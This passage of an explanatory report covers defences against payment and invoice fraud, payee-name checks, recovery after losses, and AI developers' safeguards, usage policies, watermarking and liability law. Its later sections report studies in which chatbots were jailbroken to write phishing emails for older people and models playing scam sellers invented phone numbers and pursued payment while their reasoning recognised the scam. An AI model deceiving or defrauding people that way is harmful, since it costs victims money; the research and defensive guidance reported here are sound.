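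A passkey also can't protect someone who signs in correctly and then pays a criminal. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025), which covers a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, describes this as Europe's biggest payment fraud problem.

### An invoice with a changed account number

A company needs a fixed procedure for new bank details, because an employee can't reliably judge from the email whether the request is real.

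1. Stop the payment and keep the old details in the system.
2. Call the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived.
3. Have a second person approve the change after checking the record of the call.
4. Wait for a set period, such as two working days, before paying the new account.

Suppose a British company receives a £23,000 invoice from a regular supplier. That is about the average loss per case of invoice fraud against businesses in 2025, according to figures in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. The goods, the amount and the invoice number are right, but the account number is new. The covering email says the old account is under audit. It comes from the supplier's real address, so it passes every authentication check.

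The accounts clerk ignores the phone number in the email and finds one in last year's contract. The clerk calls the supplier and asks which account it uses, without reading out the new number, so the supplier has to give the details itself. If the supplier knows nothing about a change, the company has avoided the loss, and the supplier has learned that someone may be reading its email.

If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk writes down who confirmed it, when, and where the phone number came from. The second approver checks these notes against the contract. An approver who only rereads the email adds almost no protection, because the same forgery can deceive both people. During the two-day wait, the company writes to its usual contact at the supplier about the change, giving the real supplier another chance to object. After the first payment, the clerk phones to ask whether the money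 has arrived.

Fraudsters can try to get around each step. They may send new contact details a month before the new account number, so a changed phone number needs the same checks as a changed account. They may phone the clerk using a cloned voice, so an incoming call never counts as confirmation. They may pose as a chief executive who wants to skip the wait, so the procedure cannot have exceptions for senior staff. The executives should announce that rule themselves, since a clerk will find it hard to refuse someone who seems to be the boss.

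The main drawback is an occasional late payment. If the supplier confirms by phone that its old account still works, the company can pay into it in the meantime.

### Changes to salary details

Payroll needs a separate check because the person being paid is an employee whose account a criminal may control. In the university attacks, the criminals hid the personnel system's warning emails and registered their own phone numbers. A confirmation email, or a text to a recently added number, could therefore go to the criminals.

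The payroll office should speak to the employee in person or call a number that was on file before the change. It should also send a notice outside the employee's mailbox, for example by text to the old number. Until the employee confirms, the salary should go to the old account. If a real change isn't confirmed by payday, the employee will still be paid but may have to wait or move the money.

### Payee-name checks

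Banks in Britain and much of Europe now compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains the European version. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which replies with a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible". For a close match, the payer sees the account holder's actual name. The payer then decides whether to go ahead.

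In the invoice example, the check would probably return "no match" if the new account belonged to a stranger recruited to receive the money. It gives less protection if the fraudster has opened an account under a similar company name or has an excuse ready, such as that a parent company now collects payments. It is also weak against a fake permit office, because the invoice can name the account holder as the city's "payment agent", and the applicant who enters that name will get a match.

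The British check, Confirmation of Payee, applies when someone pays a new payee. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, more than 320 organisations offer it, and it covers over 99% of firms that use Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers. Credit Connect's *Bank of Ireland fined £3.7m after missing Confirmation of Payee safeguard deadline* reports that the bank was fined for introducing the check 14 months late, which left £6.9 billion in payments to new payees without it.

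Banks in the euro area have had to offer the check since 9 October 2025. By April 2026 the European scheme had 2,768 payment providers, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). The Council planned a larger revision of the rules for November 2027. NoCash, a Romanian payments site, gives a deadline of 9 July 2027 for EU countries outside the euro.

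False alarms are the main difficulty with payee checks. ABBL's *Verification of Payee* reports that in Luxembourg's first results, 60% of checks produced a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while 7% were not possible. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, 10,000 payments at Luxembourg's rate would produce 1,400 "no match" warnings, at most one of which would concern a fraud. People who see that many false warnings will learn to ignore them. Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings* describes a British survey of about 2,000 people, some three years after Confirmation of Payee launched in 2019, in which 8% admitted paying without further checks after a warning that the details weren't an exact match.

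Better data could reduce the problem. SurePay, which sells the service, told NoCash that basic systems find a match about 44% of the time, while those in its most mature markets find one more than 80% of the time. A company can help by printing the exact name on its bank account on its invoices.

The measured benefits mostly concern mistakes rather than fraud. *Confirmation of Payee*, from Pay.UK, which operates the British scheme, reports a 53% reduction in a measure of claims to recover misdirected payments. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports a survey in which 68% of Latvians had noticed the check. Half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers, but they may have been thinking of typing errors.

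British losses to invoice fraud fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, and losses to fraudsters posing as chief executives fell from £11.9 million in 2024 to £5.6 million in 2025. In the United States, reported losses to business email compromise rose by 10% in 2025. Name checks may have contributed to the British decline, but companies also changed their procedures, and the two countries collect their figures differently.

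### The American monitoring rules

In the United States, Nacha has introduced new fraud monitoring rules for the ACH network, which it governs and which carries payroll, supplier payments and other transfers between bank accounts. The rules applied to all sending banks and the largest other participants from 20 March 2026. ePayResources' *Phase 2 of Fraud Monitoring Rules in Effect* confirms that since June they have covered every business that sends ACH payments.

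Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* says that participants must have procedures reasonably intended to identify payments that are unauthorised or made under "False Pretenses". The term covers cases where someone misrepresents their identity, their authority to act for someone else or the ownership of an account. This includes fake suppliers, fake chief executives and false requests to change salary details, but not real sellers whose goods are poor.

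Nacha lets each participant choose its own procedures. It suggests, for example, that businesses put controls on changes to supplier and payroll details, and UniBank's *2026 Nacha Rule Changes* advises its customers to require two people where appropriate. Receiving banks can look for signs of fraud, such as several salaries arriving in one new account, and may then delay access to the money or return it.

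The rules don't require anyone to check a payment before processing it, so a bank can comply and still discover the fraud only after the money has gone. They also don't change who bears the loss, and they don't cover wire transfers, which many of the fraudsters described above demanded. The full rules have applied for less than six months, which is too short to show whether they reduce fraud.

### Who gets the money back

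Since October 2024, Britain has gone further by requiring payment firms to reimburse individuals, the smallest businesses and some charities tricked into sending money by Faster Payments or CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. A firm can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a claim if the customer did not take enough care, for example by disregarding a relevant warning or failing to report the scam promptly.

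Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of such scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher share, 88%, or £316 million, by March 2026, apparently because its figure covers only claims under the rule.

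It is harder to tell how much of the fall the rule caused, because the rule applied to every firm at once and Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Frontier Economics treats the larger falls at firms with the worst earlier records as evidence that the rule worked, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve the next year anyway. Some fraud may also have moved to payments outside the rule, such as international payments, where UK Finance recorded losses of £69.6 million in 2025, up 40% in a year.

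Most employers can't rely on this protection because they are too large to qualify. In 2025 private customers recovered 71% of their losses to invoice fraud (£9.4 million of £13.3 million), while businesses recovered 38% (£10.6 million of £28.0 million). Victims of chief executive fraud, nearly all of them businesses, recovered only 20%. Victims of fraudsters who posed as utilities, government departments and similar organisations, often to demand fictitious fines or overdue tax, recovered 80%.

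### The first hours after a loss

Speed matters most because fraudsters move money on quickly. Instant payments, which made up 35.6% of credit transfers in the European payments area in early 2026, leave even less time to stop a transfer. If several people are available, they should divide these steps and start at once.

1. Call the bank on a known number, say that the payment was fraudulent and ask it to recall the money. Ask it to contact the receiving bank directly and request a freeze.
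2. Report the fraud to the police or the national reporting centre with the full transaction details. In the United States this is IC3.
3. Secure any account that the criminals may have entered, working from a different device if the first one may be infected.
4. Save the evidence before anyone deletes or tidies it.
5. Warn colleagues, customers and suppliers who may receive the next message, and stop any other payments to the same account.

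The FBI advises victims to ask their bank for a recall and any indemnification documents, in which one bank promises to cover another's losses if the recall turns out to be unjustified. For ACH payments, the receiving bank has had to answer a request for return within 10 banking days since April 2025, according to Nacha's *Summary of Upcoming Rule Changes* (2024). It doesn't have to return the money, and 10 days is too long to wait, so the victim's bank should also phone the receiving bank.

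After a complaint to IC3, its recovery team can ask banks to freeze the stolen money and can follow it to a second account or abroad. In 2025 the team acted in 3,900 incidents with attempted thefts totaling $1.164 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Domestic cases accounted for $507 million of the frozen money and the 326 international cases for $172 million.

The 58% counts money that was frozen, not necessarily all returned to its owners, and the team acted on fewer than 0.4% of the year's complaints. It therefore doesn't show a victim's average chance of recovery. The average attempted theft in these cases was nearly $300,000. People who report late, or who paid in cryptocurrency or gift cards, probably do much worse.

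Still, one case shows why a victim should report the fraud to IC3 even after the bank has tried to recover the money. The house buyers who wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as an attorney in August 2025 told their bank, and their real attorneys contacted the receiving bank without success. After the buyers complained to IC3, it requested a freeze, and the receiving bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

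Changing the password may not be enough to secure a hijacked account, because the criminal may have a session token that still works. An administrator should end all active sessions, then change the password and remove unfamiliar phone numbers, passkeys, devices and connected apps. The administrator should also look for mailbox rules that hide or forward messages, and copy those rules before deleting them, since they can show what the criminal wanted to conceal.

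The original email is better evidence than a screenshot or a forwarded copy because it shows which servers handled the message and the results of authentication checks. Victims should also keep attachments, web addresses, call times, chat messages and payment references. The IT department should export the sign-in records early, as many systems delete them after a set time.

Victims should also expect to hear from scammers who offer to recover their money. They should type IC3's address into the browser themselves, because the False Witness scammers ran a copy of its website.

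## Limiting misuse through AI developers and the law

Employers and banks can act only once a forged notice exists. AI developers can try to stop people from using their models to write one, and courts can punish those who send it.

A personnel manager might ask a chatbot for a notice telling staff that the leave policy has changed and that they must use a link to confirm by Friday that they have read it. A fraudster could ask for the same notice, and so could a security team preparing a test like the one at UC San Diego Health, which needs the policy to be false. The three cases differ in who sends the notice, whether the policy exists and where the link leads, but the chatbot usually has no information about any of these.

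Developers have several possible responses, and each has a cost for honest users.

| Response | What it can prevent | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Fraud that is obvious from the request | Security trainers and personnel staff lose help when the model misjudges them |
| Ask about the purpose | Some careless or impulsive misuse | Extra time, and pressure to reveal confidential matters |
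| Leave issuer names and rule numbers blank | Invented identifiers | A minute or two to fill them in |
| Check citations | Rules that do not exist | Slower answers, and false alarms about rules missing from the database |
| Monitor accounts | Repeated fraud by the same users | Less privacy, and some wrongful bans |

Refusals can be fairly selective. *TenetBench* (2026), a test based on professional codes of ethics, found that the models that followed the codes best did so by declining improper requests while still helping with the legitimate version of the same task. But a model can do this only if it can tell from the request what is improper, and it can't tell that from the request for a leave notice.

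A developer could ask for proof that a user represents the employer named in a notice, for example by checking that the user's business account controls the employer's domain. Asking why the user wants the notice helps little, because a fraudster can lie. Small firms without a domain would find it harder to provide proof, and so would consultants who write notices for clients.

Blank spaces and citation checks do more to prevent accidents than fraud. An office manager who has to fill in the section number will probably look it up, while a fraudster can type any number. A citation check might even improve a forgery by replacing a nonexistent rule with a real one that doesn't apply. Honest users also have to check some things themselves. *Commit or Abstain?* describes court filings from 2026 whose author admitted taking legal statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The State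 Bar of California has proposed explicitly requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

### What the developers forbid

The main developers all ban fraud. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". OpenAI's separate rules for ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks online, prohibit impersonating organisations without consent or a legal right.

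Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closest to describing fabricated notices. It prohibits misleading information about laws, regulations and an institution's procedures, as well as phishing, impersonation of organisations, and falsified government documents or employment records. The rule against impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody and fiction. The policy also prohibits opening a new account to get around a ban.

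Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans frauds, scams and deceptive claims about governmental processes. Its impersonation clause mentions only individuals, but posing as a tax office to defraud people would still count as a scam. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

None of these policies stops a personnel department from drafting a real notice. But OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review, so an employer that let a model issue disciplinary notices by itself could break OpenAI's rules even if the notices were genuine.

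The policies give developers grounds to close an account, but they don't show how the models behave. OpenAI's policy also bars "unsolicited safety testing", which could discourage outsiders from checking.

### The test with older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen, who also worked on the 101-person phishing experiment, joined Reuters journalists to test chatbots and the emails the chatbots wrote. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), they gave six models 40 requests each, in four groups of ten, for scam messages aimed at older people, including false notices about government benefits. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one group.

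The researchers then sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18%. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

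The researchers call these 12 people "compromised", but nobody lost money or gave away bank details. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI made the messages more persuasive.

The Reuters study also can't show which chatbots write more effective phishing emails. *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that five of the nine emails drew clicks: two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. None of the 33 messages written by GPT drew a click, but even a true click rate of 10% would produce that result about 3% of the time. The study was meant to assess AI-written phishing in general, according to Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters account.

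### Newer tests of refusals

There seems to be no published repeat of the experiment with older volunteers, but two studies from 2026 tested models on related frauds.

In February 2026, Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute scored how much practical help 14 models gave with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* reports 20,088 evaluations. Law enforcement and policy experts helped to design the scenarios and the six-point scale.

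The model refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases. It produced something ready to use in 5.6%, and a draft that needed more work in the remaining 6% or so. Versions that outsiders had altered to remove safeguards produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of cases. Requests to impersonate a chief executive got more help than requests involving the other two crimes.

These results look more reassuring than Heiding and Lermen's, but the two studies measured different things. Heiding and Lermen counted any phishing message as a failure, while Mai and colleagues tested their models on every stage of a crime and scored how useful each answer was. The models also gave more help when a request appeared to have a legitimate purpose, the same problem as with the leave notice. The study did not cover forged images, and the models it tested are now old.

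The best evidence on current models comes from a simulated marketplace scam. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten models play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Squire used plain instructions and did not try to evade safeguards. Each model also played the buyer in its own 120 conversations. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

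| Model playing the seller | Buyer paid, out of 120 | How most of the others ended |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | The seller refused to take part |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | The seller agreed to payment on delivery |
| Muse Spark | 58 | The seller warned the buyer |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | The seller agreed to payment on delivery |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | The seller agreed to payment on delivery |
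| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | The buyer walked away |

Neither Opus nor GPT refused often, so counting refusals would have missed most of the difference between them. Squire argues that tests should score what happens to the other party's money.

The results also suggest that a developer's reputation for refusing requests is a poor guide to how its next model will behave. In 2025, an earlier Grok was among the more compliant models and GPT-5 was among the least compliant. The tasks were different, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that either developer changed its safeguards.

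The most suspicious of the four buyer types wanted to know who the seller was before paying. Some models made up a name and phone number. Kimi K3 gave a false number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid every time. A model trying to complete a sale may therefore invent identifying details when a buyer asks for reassurance, even if nobody has asked it for false ones.

In 133 conversations, the seller recognised a possible scam in its text or recorded reasoning, and the buyer still paid. In one of them, Claude Sonnet's reasoning included the phrase "I do intend to deliver", although there was no furniture. Muse Spark, playing the buyer, treated warnings as attempts to manipulate it in 35 conversations, and in at least one of them it then paid. Developers train models to ignore hostile instructions in messages from others, and a sincere warning can look much like a hostile instruction.

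The 61% is a poor estimate of how many people would pay, because the buyers were models that Squire had instructed to want the furniture. Some sellers may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. The cost is more informative. Running both sides of all the conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment, so even a scam that rarely works could cover the cost of its AI.

### Account bans and shared leads

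Because a single request reveals little, developers also look for patterns across an account's conversations. A request for one leave notice is ordinary, but the users behind False Witness wrote as several law firms at once and asked strangers for fees. OpenAI can close such accounts, and users can appeal if they think it made a mistake. Anthropic can also warn users or limit their access. An honest business that loses its account may be unable to work while it waits for an answer. Monitoring also reduces privacy, since software, and sometimes staff, may examine private conversations.

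The July 2026 case shows why companies need each other's information. A lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate the network around Poipet. A messaging service can detect accounts contacting many strangers, or receive reports from those strangers, while an AI company can detect users translating the replies and forging the documents. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared technical signs of the network with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the users to return.

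This probably disrupted the gang more than refusing a single request would have, because a shared lead can result in several services banning the gang's accounts. No public count exists of the accounts banned, the people warned or the money saved, and the gang may have continued elsewhere under new names.

Better evidence would include how long banned groups had used the service, how many came back, and whether reports from victims fell after the bans. An AI company can supply the first two, but the third would have to come from banks, messaging services or the police.

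### When offenders use another model

In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model.

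The user's reports described hundreds of human operators and AI models running on the operators' own computers, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. It is unclear whether people or one of those models did the planning that ChatGPT had refused to do. OpenAI found matching posts online, most of which had almost no audience.

This was political manipulation rather than fraud, but a fraudster has the same options. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't see the conversations or close an account. The user can also remove the safeguards or download a version without them. Writing a fake invoice doesn't require the most capable model, and in Mai and colleagues' test a small altered model from the Llama family was more useful to criminals than nearly all the others.

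Refusals still stop people who won't bother to find another model, and they can push the rest towards weaker or less convenient tools. In the Takaichi case, the user came back to ChatGPT for editing, which gave OpenAI a detailed view of the operation. If every suspicious user moved to a local model at the first refusal, companies would lose that source of information.

### Watermarks and AI-text detection

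A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text. In a well-known design from 2023 by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland, it works roughly like this:

1. Before the model picks each word fragment, software uses a key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part.
2. The software makes green fragments slightly more likely.
3. A detector with the same key counts the green fragments in a finished text.

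If the parts are equal in size, about half the fragments in an unmarked text will be green by chance. For a text with T fragments, of which G are green, the detector calculates:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose 70% of the fragments are green. In a notice of 200 fragments, z is about 5.7, and fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would score that high by chance. In a message of 20 fragments, z is only 1.8, and about one unmarked message in 17 would have at least as many green fragments. A watermark is therefore nearly useless for a short opening email such as "Are you at your desk?"

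Official notices are also hard to watermark, because stock phrases and statute titles leave the model little choice of words. Translation or heavy rewriting can remove a watermark, and a fraudster who runs a model locally can generate text without one.

Detectors that don't rely on a watermark look for typical features of AI writing and make more mistakes. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its detector, which in a test had recognised only 26% of the AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of the human text. That tool is long out of date, but false alarms remain a particular concern for people writing in a second language. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers.

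Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't show whether a notice is genuine. A real personnel department may have used ChatGPT to write its leave policy, and people wrote the false court subpoenas of 2008. Employees need to know who issued a notice, which they can establish by checking its electronic seal or calling the supposed issuer. Detectors are more useful to researchers estimating how much fraud involves AI.

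Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that it can be detected as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. The requirement began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year gave systems already on the market a few extra months. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

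Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This duty does not cover a private email demanding a permit fee. It might cover a fake government advisory, but a forger who is already breaking fraud law is unlikely to label it. Article 50 also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which is more relevant to company chatbots that give wrong information than to forged notices.

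### Laws against impersonation and fraud

The most specific American measure is the Federal Trade Commission's Government and Business Impersonation Rule, in force since April 2024. It lets the FTC act against anyone who poses as a government body or a business, or falsely claims a connection with one. The deception must be material, meaning likely to affect people's decisions, and must involve or affect commerce. Sending a fake permit invoice would clearly qualify, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The rule might not cover the author of the Mississippi advisory if the advisory was only a prank.

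JD Supra reports that the FTC's impersonation rule covers conduct such as misusing government seals or company logos and faking email addresses. It explains that the FTC needed the rule because in 2021 the Supreme Court sharply limited the agency's power to make defendants return money. The rule lets the FTC seek refunds in federal court again, along with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (the FTC's 2025 figure).

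In the rule's first year, the FTC brought five cases and took down 13 websites that imitated its own. One case was against Superior Servicing, which allegedly took millions of dollars from student borrowers while pretending to be connected with the Department of Education. A court temporarily halted the scheme and froze its assets. In another case, the FTC accused Blackstone Legal of collecting debts that did not exist. GALA, an association of advertising lawyers, describes a similar temporary order against a debt-relief operation.

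These cases stopped harm, but they are few compared with the tens of thousands of complaints about government impersonation that the FBI received in 2025. The rule works best against companies with American assets that a court can freeze. A gang in Cambodia that collects cryptocurrency has little reason to fear a civil penalty.

Older criminal laws cover most forged notices too. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if it affects a financial institution. Posing as a federal officer and forging a federal judge's signature or a court's seal are separate federal offences. Someone who impersonates a city planner may commit wire fraud or break state law, even though a city planner isn't a federal officer.

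In Britain, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending to make a gain or cause a loss. This is an offence even if the victim never pays. The act also covers people who possess, make or supply articles for use in fraud, so a finished forgery on a laptop may be enough for a prosecution.

None of these offences requires the use of AI. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a bill introduced in Congress in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with AI. Its supporters can argue that AI lets one person attack thousands and that the punishment should reflect this. But prosecutors would have to prove that the fraudster used AI, which is impossible in many of these cases. Longer sentences also deter little if the police rarely catch the offender. The bill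 will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by the end of its term on 3 January 2027.

Heiding and Lermen suggest requiring people who register domains to prove their identity. This might do more to limit misuse, because fraudsters often need a domain of their own to send notices and host a fake website. But honest registrants would lose some anonymity, and fraudsters could use stolen identities, hijacked accounts or registrars in countries without the requirement.

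### Liability for AI providers

Governments could also hold AI companies responsible for fraud committed with their models. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to firms that supply the means of impersonation when they know, or have reason to know, of that use. Legal Dive said the proposal could affect providers of AI and payment tools, and StateScoop described it as a measure against AI platforms. The rule that took effect that April does not include this extension.

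Heiding and Lermen would go further and legally require AI companies to monitor for and disrupt misuse, with possible civil liability for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. A broader American bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue developers over defective design.

The case for liability rests on incentives, because developers earn money from subscriptions while fraud victims bear the losses. Those victims can seldom sue a gang abroad. Some models refused far more often than others in the same tests, so better safeguards are evidently possible. Voluntary monitoring varies between companies, and a developer can cut it when money is short. Britain already makes payment firms refund many fraud victims, even though the firms did not commit the fraud.

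But a payment firm can identify the disputed transfer it handled, while an AI company handles text that may be identical to an honest customer's. The victim usually can't show which model wrote the notice, or that a human-written one would have failed. To protect itself from liability, a company might keep more private conversations and refuse more legitimate requests. Liability would also be hard to apply when fraudsters run a model on their own computers. Holding everyone who publishes an open model liable could stop useful research and still leave existing copies in circulation.

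*Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't settle whether developers are liable for fraud committed with their models. The airline had put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers, whereas a developer has much less control over how a fraudster uses a general-purpose model.

The evidence better supports requiring AI companies to act on credible warnings than holding them responsible for every loss. A company that ignores a credible warning about a particular account is more clearly at fault than one whose model once wrote a plausible leave notice. The law could require hosted services to investigate such warnings, act within a set time, preserve the relevant records and offer users a prompt appeal. A court could then examine what the company knew and how it responded, without having to guess the customer's intent from the wording of a notice.
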